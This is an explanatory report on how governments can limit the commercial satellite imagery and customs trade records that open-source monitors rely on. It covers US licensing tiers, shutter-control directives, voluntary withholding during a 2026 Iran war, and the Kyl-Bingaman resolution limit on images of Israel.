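# Government restrictions on commercial satellite imagery and trade data used for open-source verification

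## What open-source monitors buy, and where a government can intervene

Open-source verification means using information that anyone may lawfully obtain or buy to check what states and companies do, or claim to have done. Open-source monitors work outside government and include newsrooms, institutes that study the spread of nuclear weapons, human rights groups and, more recently, research bodies that track the construction of AI data centres and the movement of AI chips. They have no spy satellites and no power to demand a company's books. Much of their material is free, such as social media video, court filings and scientific satellite data. They buy other satellite images from imagery vendors, and searchable access to customs and shipping records from trade-data vendors, which collect those records. Both kinds of vendor depend on governments for permission to operate, for revenue or for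 the records themselves. A government can therefore limit what monitors see by acting on the vendors, without acting against the monitors themselves.

A *Washington Post* investigation during the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran illustrates what monitors can do with purchased data. Iran had released satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on sites of the United States and its partners, and the reporters needed to verify them because Iran was a party to the war. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that they compared the Iranian images with the latest high-resolution ones they could get from Planet Labs, a San Francisco vendor, and with lower-resolution ones from Copernicus, Europe's public satellite programme. The Iranian images appeared to be genuine. A separate search of older Planet images found ten damaged or destroyed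 structures that the Iranian images did not show. The *Post* counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Planet had by then stopped releasing new images of the region at the US government's request. *Blind Spots* reports that newer images would have allowed the team to be more precise and fully confident that the Iranian images were real.

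### Detail, frequency and age of an image

Most of the images that monitors buy are optical. The camera records reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. Ground sample distance (GSD) is the width on the ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller GSD means more detail. A car about 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide disappears inside a single 10-metre pixel. It covers one or two pixels at 3 metres and roughly 90 at 30 centimetres. A monitor can follow the clearing of a building site or the growth of a large hall with 10-metre images, but needs sub-metre images to tell one kind of vehicle from another.

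Vendors quote GSD for a camera that looks straight down, but satellites often look at an angle, which makes each pixel cover more ground. The European company Airbus owns and operates a pair of satellites called Pléiades Neo. For these, *Pléiades Neo Satellite*, from the reseller Apollo Mapping, lists a GSD of 30 cm straight down, 39 cm at 30 degrees and 56 cm at 45 degrees.

A satellite that tilts further can photograph more places on each orbit, which raises its revisit rate (how often it can photograph the same place) but reduces the detail in its images. In *Pléiades Neo*, Airbus advertises a daily revisit anywhere on Earth. According to Apollo Mapping, the published rates (daily within 30 degrees, twice daily within 46) assume the four satellites that Airbus originally planned, and should halve with only two in orbit. If so, a customer who wants a picture every day has to accept angles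 at which the pixel is nearly twice as wide as advertised. Cloud further lowers the real rate for every optical fleet.

How much land a fleet can photograph in a day determines whether an image of a given place exists. Planet's small satellites, which produce its PlanetScope images, photograph nearly all of the Earth's land every day, whether or not anyone has asked. Fleets with sub-metre resolution cannot do this. Vantor (2024), a US vendor called Maxar until 2025, puts its capacity at nearly 7 million square kilometres a day, less than 5% of the land surface. Customers of such a fleet can search the vendor's archive of existing images or pay for tasking, which is an order for a new image of a chosen place. According to Planet's *Choosing what to buy*, a customer tasking SkySat, Planet's sub-metre fleet, draws an area of at least 25 square kilometres, picks a time window, and chooses between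 a best-effort attempt and reserved satellite time. Delivery can follow within three hours of capture.

Tasking a satellite helps only monitors who already know where to look. Often a place becomes interesting after something has happened there, and then an archive of daily images is the only record. Logan Williams of Bellingcat, an open-source investigative group, told CJR that Planet's coverage and frequency had let his team find new stories and track ships carrying stolen grain. Such ships often hide or falsify their reported positions.

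Two other kinds of sensor fill some of the gaps that optical cameras leave. Thermal sensors record the heat from a surface, which can indicate whether a large plant is running. The best-known free one, on the US Landsat satellites, has a GSD of 100 metres according to terrabyte's *Landsat satellite missions*, so it can pick out a hot industrial site but not individual machines. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radar pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. SAR images are hard to read by eye, but a collapsed building scatters the pulses differently from a standing one, and software can flag the change by comparing passes from before and after an attack. Bellingcat used such a tool with free data from the European satellite Sentinel-1 to map damage across Iran and the Gulf.

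### What the main sources offer, and at what price

The free public satellites produce the coarsest images. Sentinel-2, the Copernicus optical mission, has two satellites that together pass over the same point on the equator every five days, according to ESA's *Facts and figures*. Landsat 8 and 9 each repeat their track every 16 days, eight days apart, according to the US Geological Survey's *Landsat 8-9 Operational Land Imager / Thermal Infrared Sensor Level-1, Collection 2* (2020). The table takes the resolution of Vantor's satellites from *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, a guide from the Polar Geospatial Center at the University of Minnesota. Most of the prices are those LandInfo, a US reseller, published in January 2026 for North American customers. The SkySat prices are a likely reading of Planet's *Choose a Plan*, where a printing error doubles the digits.

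| Source | Best GSD | Revisit rate | Price per km² | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (European public) | 10 m | 5 days | Free | ESA |
| Landsat 8 and 9 (US public) | 30 m in most bands | 8 days together | Free | USGS |
| PlanetScope (Planet) | 3 m | Near-daily | Annual contract by area | Planet |
| SkySat (Planet) | 50 cm | Several times a day | About $6 archive, $12 to $40 new | Planet |
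| WorldView-3 and Legion (Vantor) | 31 to 34 cm | Up to 15 times a day over the most populated areas, by Vantor's account | $25.50 archive, $32.50 new | PGC, Vantor, LandInfo |
| Pléiades Neo (Airbus) | 30 cm | Daily, by Airbus's account | $22.50 archive, $32.50 new | Airbus, LandInfo |

The minimum order affects the cost of an image as much as the price per square kilometre does. LandInfo sells no less than 25 square kilometres of Vantor imagery, so a colour image at 30 cm costs about $640 from the archive and $810 new, even if the monitor needs to see only one building. The minimum for a new Airbus image is 100 square kilometres, so a new Pléiades Neo image costs $3,250. Archive images from Airbus's older 50 cm satellites start at about $310. A small organisation can afford a single image, but new Vantor images of one site every week for a year would cost about $42,000 before any discount.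 LandInfo also adds 80% for new 30 cm images of certain places in high demand. Emily Tripp, who directs the London conflict watchdog Airwars, told CJR that investigators increasingly need expensive imagery to be believed.

Planet charges more for newer PlanetScope images. For one plan, its *Monitoring Credits Overview* lists a price of 25 credits per square kilometre for an image more than 30 days old and 225 for one less than 18 hours old. A vendor that already sorts its images by age could presumably impose a two-week hold on a region with few changes to its systems. Such a hold would deprive monitors of the most valuable images. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that independent checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while competing accounts of it are still open to challenge.

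### What trade records contain

A satellite image can show that a building has gone up, but it seldom shows who supplied the equipment inside. Monitors turn to trade records for that.

A company that hands cargo to a shipping line receives a bill of lading, which serves as a receipt and sets out the terms of carriage. It typically lists the shipper, the consignee (the party due to receive the goods), the ports, the number of packages and the weight, and describes the goods in ordinary words. The carrier gathers the bills for a voyage into a manifest, the list of cargo that it files with customs. The importer or its broker files a separate customs declaration, which adds the goods' value, country of origin and HS code.

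HS codes come from the Harmonized System, the World Customs Organization's international classification of traded goods. The first six digits mean the same everywhere, and countries may add more. Chapter 85 covers electrical machinery, heading 8542 covers electronic integrated circuits, and subheading 8542.31 covers processors and controllers. A costly processor for training AI models and a cheap controller for a washing machine can both fall under 8542.31, so the code rarely identifies a product. The free-text description on a bill of lading sometimes gives a model number, but just as often it gives something like "computer parts".

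National statistical offices add up the declarations by HS code, partner country and month, and publish the totals. These statistics are usually free and fairly complete, but they name no companies. A monitor can use them to learn that a country's imports of processors tripled in a quarter, and can check that figure against mirror data, the trading partner's record of the same flow. To learn which company bought the processors, the monitor needs the manifest or the declaration.

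Trade-data vendors such as Panjiva and ImportGenius depend on what customs authorities release. Some authorities are legally required to release manifests, as in the United States for much of the cargo arriving by sea. Others sell extracts from declarations, and in some countries vendors buy from intermediaries or get only the public totals. The vendors then merge variant spellings of company names, infer missing HS codes from the descriptions, link subsidiaries to their parents, and sell subscriptions to the result. An empty search is weak evidence that no goods moved, because they may have moved by a route or into a country whose records no vendor holds.

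### The two supply chains and where states can act

A commercial satellite image requires a funded satellite and, in countries that regulate the business, a licence to operate it. The satellite takes the picture and sends it by radio to a ground station when it next passes over one (the downlink). The operator's software then corrects the raw frame. For PlanetScope, Planet removes sensor errors and matches the frame to reference images so that each pixel is in the right place on the map, before a standard image enters the archive that customers search. Customers' access depends on the terms of sale. Planet tells buyers of tasked images that it may restrict access over certain areas. Some customers buy through resellers, which adds another company between the satellite and the user. The image licence also limits what the user may do after the sale. LandInfo's default licence for Vantor images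 covers a single user and internal purposes, and additional users cost extra.

A trade record takes a shorter path to the monitor. A carrier files the manifest with the customs authority, which stores it and releases all or part of it. A vendor then cleans and indexes the released data, and the monitor searches the vendor's database.

A state can interfere with either chain in four ways, and they act at different links.

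1. Law. The United States has required a licence of every US operator since 1992, and the licence allows the government to issue a limited-operations directive, a formal order to stop collecting or distributing certain data for a time, commonly called shutter control. According to CJR, no US government has formally used this power. Sanctions extend the reach of law to foreign companies, as in May 2026, when the United States penalised three Chinese firms for supplying imagery to Iran. In the trade chain, law fixes what the carrier must file, which fields customs may release, and whether a company can keep its name out of them.

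2. Contract. A government can buy up the supply, as the Pentagon did in October 2001 with all the available tasking on the one commercial satellite then able to photograph Afghanistan at high resolution. It can also withdraw what it pays for on behalf of others, and in 2025 the United States briefly cut Ukraine off from images that it had purchased. Buyers know the risk: Apollo Mapping advertises Pléiades Neo partly on the ground that government contracts cannot push other customers aside. A customs authority that sells its records has a similar hold over the vendors that buy them, through the conditions it attaches to resale.

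3. Request. Voluntary withholding is a vendor's delay, blurring or refusal of data without a formal legal order, whether or not a government asked for it. It takes effect at the archive or in the terms of sale. The vendor can say no, at least on paper, but Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50% in 2025, according to CJR, and a company in that position has reasons to agree that no court will ever examine. Nothing prevents an official from making the same kind of approach to a trade-data vendor.

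4. Closing the source. Free satellites are free because governments pay for them. The Trump administration has defunded the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether commercial providers could take over. For trade records this is the bluntest means of all, since a customs authority that stops releasing manifests cuts off every vendor at once.

What can be recovered later also depends on the stage at which a government intervenes. If a vendor withholds an image its satellite has already taken, the image stays in the archive, and a later release can still settle what happened for a historian or a court, though too late for the news. Images bought under an exclusive purchase also survive, in the buyer's possession. If the government orders a vendor to stop collecting images, or if the satellite is never built, there is nothing to release. When a government closes public access to trade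 data, the records mostly survive inside the customs authority, where monitors cannot reach them.

Substitutes are also much easier to find for images than for trade records. Any satellite that passes overhead can photograph the same damaged roof, so the *Post*'s reporters were able to use Iranian and European pictures instead. The only other official record of a shipment is usually the importing country's, which helps only if that country publishes it and the exporter described the goods honestly.

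## US satellite licences and the power to order imagery withheld

The US government's most direct legal control over a satellite imagery vendor is the licence to operate the satellite. The images themselves are not subject to US export control, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs FAQ’s*. Congress created the licence in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, now section 60101 onwards of Title 51 of the US Code. The Outer Space Treaty obliges states to authorise and supervise what private parties do in space, and the Act gives the Secretary of Commerce that task for satellites that photograph the Earth. Commerce delegated the work to one of its agencies, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The detailed rules are in Part 960 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which Commerce replaced entirely in 2020.

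### Who needs a licence, and who decides

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), anyone who operates an imaging satellite from inside the United States needs a licence, whatever their nationality. So does any US citizen, permanent resident or company that operates one from abroad. The operator is whoever has the final say over what the instrument collects. According to NOAA's notice introducing the rule, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), a company that only rents out a ground station needs no licence. The rule does not cover a European company that controls its satellites from Europe, or the resellers, researchers and newsrooms that use the images.

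An applicant describes its instrument, including the smallest ground sample distance it can achieve, how far it can tilt and how many square kilometres it can photograph in an hour. Commerce has seven days to check that the application is complete and seven more to place the system in one of three tiers, in consultation with the Departments of Defense and State. It must grant or refuse the licence within 60 days of finding the application complete. It presumes that the applicant will obey the law unless it has specific, credible evidence to the contrary, and it cannot refuse a licence on the grounds that the satellite would take unusually revealing pictures. Defense and State therefore have to address any concerns about such pictures through the tier and the licence conditions.

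A memorandum of April 2017 sets out how the departments consult each other on licence applications. Its principal parties are Commerce, State, Defense and Interior, which includes the US Geological Survey and its Landsat archive. The Director of National Intelligence and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise. Commerce sends each of them a copy of an application within three working days. Defense decides what national security requires, and State does the same for foreign policy and international obligations. A dispute can go from a working-level committee to assistant secretaries, under secretaries, cabinet members and finally the President. At each committee stage the chair, a Commerce official, must draft a licence containing the conditions that Defense or State considers necessary, which puts Commerce at a disadvantage in any dispute over them.

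The 2020 rule limited the full sequence to temporary conditions on novel systems. Disputes over a system's tier now start with the assistant secretaries. Where the memorandum and the rule conflict, the rule prevails.

The Commerce Department also dropped its requirement that licensees offer images to the Interior Department before deleting them. A vendor may now erase part of its archive without giving any public body the chance to keep it.

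### How foreign availability sorts satellites into tiers

Until 2020 the government tried to protect secrets by attaching permanent restrictions to licences. That worked while US companies were the only source of good commercial images. According to NOAA's notice, there were 25 US licences and roughly 29 foreign systems in 2006, and by 2020 more than an estimated 250 further foreign systems were operating or planned. By then some US restrictions had become pointless. Licences barred US radar vendors from imaging at a resolution finer than 0.5 metres, while foreign competitors were selling radar images at 0.24 metres.

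In 2019, the Commerce Department proposed to keep sorting satellites by the risk they posed, but commenters objected that nearly every commercial system would count as high-risk. The final rule instead sorts satellites by whether customers can already get equivalent images from sources outside US regulation. Brian Weeden of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, told Breaking Defense that much of the burden had moved from satellite operators to the national security community (*Commerce Slashes Restrictions On Remote Sensing Sats*, 2020).

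| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else offers equivalent data | At least one source outside US licensing | Other US licensees only | Nobody |
| Limited-operations directives | Do not apply | Apply | Apply |
| Photographing other satellites in detail | No special condition | Needs the other owner's consent and five days' notice to Commerce | Same as Tier 2, unless a temporary condition varies it |
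| Conditions written for the individual system | None | None | Temporary, at first for up to a year |

Licensees in all three tiers must report malfunctions within seven days, certify once a year that the facts in their licences are still true, admit inspectors at 48 hours' notice and observe a separate limit on how detailed their images of Israel can be.

Tier 1 vendors are exempt from limited-operations directives, or shutter control, because ordering them to withhold imagery would achieve little. If a foreign company sells the same pictures, the US vendor would lose its customers and the pictures would stay on the market. Since the 2020 rule took effect, not every US licence has carried this power, because Commerce reissued existing licences under the new tiers. CJR's description of every US licence as carrying it is therefore out of date.

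NOAA's notice works through the example of a satellite that records short-wave infrared light at a ground sample distance of 10 metres. Commerce first looks at what the instrument can do, so one capable of 1-metre images counts as a 1-metre system even if the operator promises to sell only 5-metre ones. Commerce then compares the basic images, without anything later processing could add, with what others offer. Data count as available if a non-government user can get them readily and consistently, so free images from Europe's Copernicus programme qualify. Commerce compares detail, revisit rate, spectral bands and the area photographed to judge whether one product could replace the other in the market.

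If only other US licensees offer such 10-metre infrared images, the satellite is in Tier 2 and its operator must obey directives. Once a foreign operator offers equivalent images for sale, the satellite moves to Tier 1 and its operator no longer has to obey them. It stays in Tier 1 even if the foreign operator later goes out of business, because Commerce can move a system to a higher-numbered tier only when the licensee requests a licence change that requires the move. If nobody had offered such images, the satellite would have started in Tier 3.

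The test involves more judgement than this example suggests. The Defense and State departments may argue for a different tier on security or diplomatic grounds unrelated to availability. Whether data are "equivalent" also depends on many qualities, so two satellites with the same ground sample distance can end up in different tiers.

Outsiders cannot easily work out which tier the main vendors fall into. NOAA's *0648-0174 Supporting Statement Part A*, a 2025 paperwork filing, says the licensing office does not publish what licensees submit because nearly all of it is proprietary. On GSD alone, Airbus's images are a close substitute for Vantor's best, which would suggest Tier 1 for Vantor. Planet's daily coverage of most of the Earth's land has no commercial equal, according to CJR, which would suggest Tier 3, or Tier 2 if another US licensee could match it. If that reading is right, the government's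 legal power is strongest over Planet's archive, which monitors need most when they did not know in advance where to look.

### The conditions lifted in 2023 and the licensing office since

Temporary conditions on a Tier 3 satellite give the government time to adapt to a new kind of image, for instance by changing how it hides its own activities. Defense or State proposes the conditions, and Commerce must consider whether the risk is specific and compelling, whether the condition would work and whether anything milder would do, but the rule requires it to accept the proposing department's judgement on each point as final. A condition lasts for up to a year after the government gets its first usable data from the system. Commerce can extend it twice, by up to a year each time. The Secretary of Defense or State must personally request any further extension.

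The first temporary conditions reached their three-year limit on 19 July 2023. Commerce removed 39 conditions from Tier 3 licences, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. The department lifted all the temporary conditions on X-band radar, a short-wavelength type of SAR, and some on rapid revisits. It also reduced a worldwide restriction on certain imaging modes to less than 1% of the Earth's surface. SpaceNews reported that the changes let several companies sell sharper images or offer new services.

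A small number of conditions stayed in force at the Defense Secretary's request, and the Secretary must justify them again each year. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the licensing office gave no detailed list of the conditions it had removed because it writes them for each firm individually. A monitor who cannot get an image of a site therefore cannot easily tell whether a remaining condition is the reason.

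The office that runs this system, Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs, is small for its workload. It had issued 223 licences by July 2023. In 2025 NOAA expected about 30 applications a year, twice its previous estimate, and budgeted less than two full-time federal positions to handle the paperwork. In February 2025 mass firings at NOAA left the office with no senior staff, and licence holders received emails telling them to write to NOAA's lawyers instead, according to Breaking Defense's *Firings sap NOAA office responsible for licensing remote sensing satellite firms* (2025). The following month Breaking Defense (2025) reported that NOAA had reinstated top commercial space officials, including the head of its space traffic programme.

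The official text of the rule, Part 960, showed no amendment as of 6 August 2026. In November 2022 the licensing office joined the Office of Space Commerce, whose *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs* page still listed it as a division in September 2026.

Staff losses matter to monitors mainly because a satellite's tier depends on someone noticing that foreign vendors sell equivalent images. Outside parties can report such sales to the office on a short form, the Data Availability Notification. NOAA expects to receive three of these forms a year. An office without senior staff would presumably be slow to act on them, and until it did, a vendor that should be in Tier 1 would remain subject to directives.

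### One directive from request to expiry

If the Defense Department wants to stop new images of a port from being distributed while troops embark there, the 2017 memorandum sets the procedure. The Secretary of Defense consults the Director of National Intelligence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. (If the reason were diplomatic, the Secretary of State would take the lead.) Defense staff then try to agree terms with Commerce, leaving time for the Secretary of Commerce to object in person. In an emergency, the Secretary of Defense can skip this consultation.

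The Secretary of Defense, or an acting Secretary, must make the decision personally and tell Commerce which security interest is at risk. Commerce cannot refuse and must notify the licensees immediately. A Secretary of Commerce who thinks the order unwise can complain to the President's national security adviser, but the order takes effect in the meantime. The adviser may call the cabinet members together or refer the matter to the President, and the memorandum sets a target of seven working days for settling it.

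Each Tier 2 and Tier 3 vendor keeps two contacts on file in case of a directive to withhold imagery. The vendor must be able to encrypt the affected data immediately. While the directive is in force, Commerce may inspect any part of the vendor's system without the usual notice. A vendor that disobeys risks civil penalties, and Commerce can ask a federal court to suspend or terminate its licence.

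Under the memorandum, the departments should restrict only the "smallest area" for the "shortest period necessary" and consider measures short of a ban, such as delaying the images of the port, reducing their detail or obscuring part of the frame. The memorandum says that restrictions "should" stay within the limits on area and time, but it sets no maximum in square kilometres or days and states that it gives nobody an enforceable right. The limits are therefore weaker than CJR suggests when it presents them as an assurance that came with the 2020 rule. Their wording comes from the 2017 memorandum, which Commerce attached to the rule as an appendix.

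A directive also does not need an end date. The rule describes it as temporary but does not require the periodic renewal that applies to Tier 3 conditions. The directive would presumably last until the Secretary who asked for it decided that the danger had passed.

A vendor has little recourse against a directive. The rule lists six kinds of decision that a company can appeal within Commerce, including licence refusals, tier assignments and licence conditions, but directives are not among them. It also bars appeals to the extent that they concern military or foreign affairs. A vendor's best chance is to get into Tier 1 before a directive is issued. It can contest its tier within 21 days of receiving it, and can later submit evidence that foreign companies now offer the same images. Tier 1 vendors are not subject to directives, because the rule forbids Commerce to add conditions to an existing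 licence on its own initiative. However, Commerce could rewrite the rule, and the Act still allows conditions to be imposed after a licence is issued.

The vendor's customers have no part in the procedure, and neither the rule nor the memorandum requires the government to tell them about a directive or publish it.

### A state's claim to images of its own territory

The Act requires every licensee to offer a government, on request, the images it has collected of that government's territory, without delay and on reasonable terms. This licence condition goes back to principles on remote sensing that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1986. At the time, many states feared that richer countries would know more about their land and resources than they did.

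The right covers existing images and does not oblige the vendor to take new ones. It gives the government no veto over sales to others. One commenter on the 2020 rule worried about what governments might do with such images and about privacy and civil liberties. NOAA replied that it had no power to drop a condition that Congress had imposed. A government under investigation can therefore claim images that the monitors investigating it can get only if the vendor is willing to sell.

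The duty to supply imagery does not apply where the law or a licence condition prohibits it. Sanctions could therefore block a request from a hostile state, and a directive could block one from a friendly state. A vendor's voluntary promise to withhold images is neither a law nor a licence condition, so as the rule is worded, a government could still ask for pictures of its own territory in the withheld area after newspapers had lost access.

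### The First Amendment argument

US courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are government orders that stop publication in advance rather than penalise it afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), however, it had suggested that a government at war might prevent publication of troop locations or the sailing dates of troop ships.

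A directive looks much like a prior restraint, because it blocks distribution of every image of a given area before anyone has examined what each one shows. The images of the port in the example would fall close to the exception in *Near*, but an order covering a whole country would also suppress pictures of bombed schools and burning oil depots, which readers have good reason to want to see.

Defenders of the power usually argue that an order to withhold imagery binds only the licensee, which accepted the condition when it took the licence. A newspaper may still print any image it already holds or can buy elsewhere. CJR considers the power "largely insulated" from a First Amendment challenge for these reasons.

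The reply works better for an order to stop taking pictures than for an order to stop distributing pictures already taken. An order to stop taking pictures regulates the use of a satellite, and the Supreme Court held in *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965) that the right to publish does not include an unlimited right to gather information. An order to stop distribution is harder to defend because it forbids a vendor to show images it already has. Vendors also publish on their own behalf, as Vantor did in early March 2026 with a blog post about reconstruction at Iranian nuclear and missile sites. Accepting a licence does not settle the matter either, because US courts have often refused to let the government make giving up free speech a condition of a permit.

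The 2020 rule probably improved the government's chances in court because it limited the power to withhold images to vendors whose images have no foreign equivalent. A judge would want to know whether withholding the images could prevent the harm. It is also unclear who would sue. A vendor that earns much of its income from defence contracts is unlikely to, and a newsroom would first have to convince a court that an order addressed to another company had injured it.

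### Whether the power has ever been used

CJR cited no official source for its claim that the government has never formally used shutter control, and official documents only partly support it. *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*, a January 2002 Congressional Research Service report, predicted a court challenge to shutter control "if and when it is invoked", which implies that the government had not yet used the power. The report added that the government had avoided such a challenge by buying exclusive rights to satellite images of Afghanistan.

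The later evidence is thinner. NOAA's 2020 notice discusses directives at length without mentioning an actual case, but its subject was the new rule, so it didn't need to list past orders. No directive has become known since then, which proves little because the government could send one to a few companies without announcing it. CJR's claim is plausible and consistent with the public record, but a confidential order after 2002 remains possible.

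The government has had little reason to issue a directive openly. A cabinet member must personally decide to issue one, and it could lead to a lawsuit that the government might lose. The government can instead ask vendors to withhold imagery voluntarily, which requires neither a cabinet member nor a stated security interest and can reach vendors in Tier 1. In April 2026, it asked "all satellite imagery providers" to voluntarily withhold images of the Iran war, according to an email from Planet that Michigan Public (2026) quoted.

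## The US resolution limit on satellite images of Israel

Every US imaging licence limits how detailed the vendor's images of Israel may be. The limit comes from section 1064 of the 1997 defence authorisation act, known as the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment after two of its sponsors, Senators Jon Kyl and Jeff Bingaman. A federal agency may license private satellite imagery of Israel only if it is "no more detailed or precise" than the imagery of Israel already available from commercial sources. A second clause applies the same limit to imagery of Israel that the government declassifies from its own spy satellites. Unlike a limited-operations directive, the limit needs no cabinet decision and applies in peace as well as war. According to *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* (Fradley, 2020), the United States has imposed no such blanket limit on any other part of the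 world.

### The security case for the law

In *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine* (2018), Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley, Oxford archaeologists who used satellite images to monitor ancient sites, trace the amendment to several years of Israeli alarm about the new American imaging industry. In 1994 a US company called Eyeglass planned a ground station in Riyadh, which would have given the Saudi authorities detailed pictures of the whole region. Bingaman and Kyl led members of Congress in writing letters of protest, and in May 1995 Eyeglass promised that its satellites would not cover Israel.

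President Clinton had ordered the release of more than 860,000 old spy satellite photographs. One of them, a 1971 picture of Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, appeared on the front page of the newspaper *Yediot Aharonot* on 25 June 1996. Kyl introduced his amendment the next day and argued that Clinton's order could unintentionally harm Israel's security.

The argument had some force in 1996. A hostile state or armed group without its own satellites would have had to buy detailed pictures, and US companies were about to become the main sellers. In *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, a briefing by NOAA's licensing office, Brothers (2020) called the amendment an effective control while most imaging systems were under US jurisdiction. Israeli officials still valued the amendment in 2020, when Amnon Harari, the head of Israel's space programmes, said it was "always preferable to be seen blurred", according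 to *The U.S. has special rules for satellites over one country* by the US broadcaster NPR.

### How "available" becomes a number

The amendment does not state the limit in metres. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2006) explains how the Commerce Department would determine it. NOAA interpreted "commercial sources" to mean companies outside the United States and adopted the foreign availability test from export control. Under that test, a foreign product counts if it is comparable in quality, buyers can get it, and there is enough of it to make the US restriction ineffective. For Israel, the Department would look for the finest resolution "readily and consistently available in sufficient quantities" from foreign sellers. The Department promised to check at least once a year and to publish its findings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

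The Code of Federal Regulations now forbids licensees to distribute images of Israel at a finer resolution than the limit most recently published there. The condition restricts distribution, so a vendor may take a sharper image and coarsen it before sale, although the amendment also mentions collection. The condition also covers products that a vendor derives from its images. Brothers described the limit as "instrument agnostic", meaning it applies to radar as well as optical cameras.

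According to Brothers, a US reseller may sell a foreign operator's images of Israel without restriction because resellers need no licence. This explains how Google Earth could show sharp Airbus images of parts of the West Bank and the Golan Heights before 2020. The University of Oxford's *Scientists call for ‘open skies’ imagery over Israel and Palestine* (2018) described this as "quiet resistance" to the regulation, but the US limit did not apply to those images because they came from European satellites.

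### Gaza, the West Bank and the Golan Heights

The amendment refers only to "Israel". NOAA's 2006 rule used "Israeli territory" in its planning guidance for applicants. The current rule refers to "the State of Israel", as does NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020), which set the present resolution limit. The current rule does not define the term, and none of these texts mentions Gaza, the West Bank or the Golan.

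On an ordinary reading, the limit does not cover Gaza or the West Bank, because the United States has recognised neither as part of Israel. But President Trump proclaimed in March 2019 that the United States recognised the Golan Heights as part of Israel, so a cautious licensee would have to assume that the limit applies there.

In practice vendors have applied the limit to all three. Zerbini and Fradley attribute this to no US government having recognised a Palestinian state. That may explain the politics, but it is a weak legal argument, because land can lie outside Israel without belonging to a state the US recognises. A more practical reason is that vendors gain nothing by testing where the limit applies. Joe Morrison of Umbra, a US radar vendor, told the space news outlet Payload that if a corner of an image includes Israel, his company applies the limit to the whole scene, even when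 the subject is Gaza, Lebanon or Egypt (*Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*). Gaza is at most about 12 kilometres wide, so many images of it will include some of Israel. NOAA could settle the question with a map or a sentence in a notice, but it did neither in 2020.

### What analysts could see at 2 metres

According to Zerbini and Fradley, NOAA accepted a 1-metre limit in November 1996, on the grounds that Russia was selling 2-metre film images of roughly the same quality as 1-metre digital ones. In July 1998 the State and Commerce Departments changed the limit to 2 metres after concluding that nobody could readily buy 1-metre images, and it stayed there for 22 years.

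A vehicle 5 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers 12.5 square metres. The table divides that area by the area of one pixel.

| GSD | Where the figure comes from | Pixels covering the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | US limit for Israel, 1998 to 2020 | 3 |
| 0.82 m | Ikonos, the best US commercial satellite in 2000 | 19 |
| 0.5 m | Airbus's first Pléiades satellites, from 2012 | 50 |
| 0.4 m | US limit for Israel since 2020 | 78 |
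| 0.3 m | Pléiades Neo, from 2021 | 139 |

A vehicle that covers three pixels at 2-metre resolution is indistinguishable from a shed. At 0.4 metres the same vehicle covers 75 pixels, enough to show its outline and often to tell a lorry from a car.

Ikonos could photograph the nuclear site at Dimona at 0.82 metres, but the public version of the image was reduced to 2 metres, which left about one pixel for every six in the original. The reactor's dome, roughly 18 metres across, still spanned nine pixels, so an analyst could locate the main buildings. The declassified 1971 spy photograph was about as detailed as the image a US company could lawfully sell three decades later, and an analyst could compare the two to see whether anything large had been added. Vehicles, pipework and small vents, which might indicate what went on inside the buildings, were too small to identify.

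The same limit hindered archaeologists. Zerbini and Fradley could follow new building and the spread of farmland in images at 2-metre resolution, but they needed sub-metre images to find looters' pits or small encroachments on a site. They compared Google Earth's images of two ancient mounds 35 kilometres apart, one in Jordan and the other at Jericho in the West Bank. The vendor had coarsened the Jericho image, which was probably once as sharp as the Jordanian one.

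The limit affected the evidence that Palestinians and human rights investigators could gather about Israel's conduct. Al-Shabaka's *Satellite Imagery and the Palestine-Israel Exception*, a commentary from a Palestinian policy network, argues that it made damage from the Gaza wars of 2008–9, 2012 and 2014 much harder to measure, and that blurred images hindered documentation of home demolitions and settlement building. The commentary acknowledges that large demolitions were visible at 2 metres, so the limit did most to obscure single houses and partial damage. The UN's satellite analysis service got around the limit in 2014 by using Pléiades images to assess damage in Gaza, but this required a budget and the knowledge that such images were on sale.

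### Foreign images from 2012 and the 2018 refusal

Airbus's two Pléiades satellites were launched in December 2011 and December 2012. They record images at a resolution of 0.7 metres, which Airbus resamples to 0.5 metres. By the time Zerbini and Fradley mapped the available archives, Pléiades images covered all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. South Korea's Kompsat-3 also offered full coverage at 0.5 metres. Its successor, Kompsat-3A, offered images resampled to 0.4 metres, but its archive covered only about 6% of Israel and 16% of the Palestinian territories.

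Under the test NOAA published in 2006, images like these should have led to a lower limit. Zerbini and Fradley found no sign of the promised annual findings in the Federal Register, and only a brief mention elsewhere of a 2007 review that had changed nothing. Fradley recalls that they assembled their evidence in two weeks in March 2017, partly by buying sharp images of the region from US resellers. They wrote to NOAA and received no reply, but by August it had begun its own review.

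That review took more than a year and reached the opposite conclusion. NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018) acknowledged that foreign satellites were taking higher-resolution images of Israel but found that "very little" of this imagery was for sale. NOAA added that customers had to apply for it and that the licence often prevented them from passing it on.

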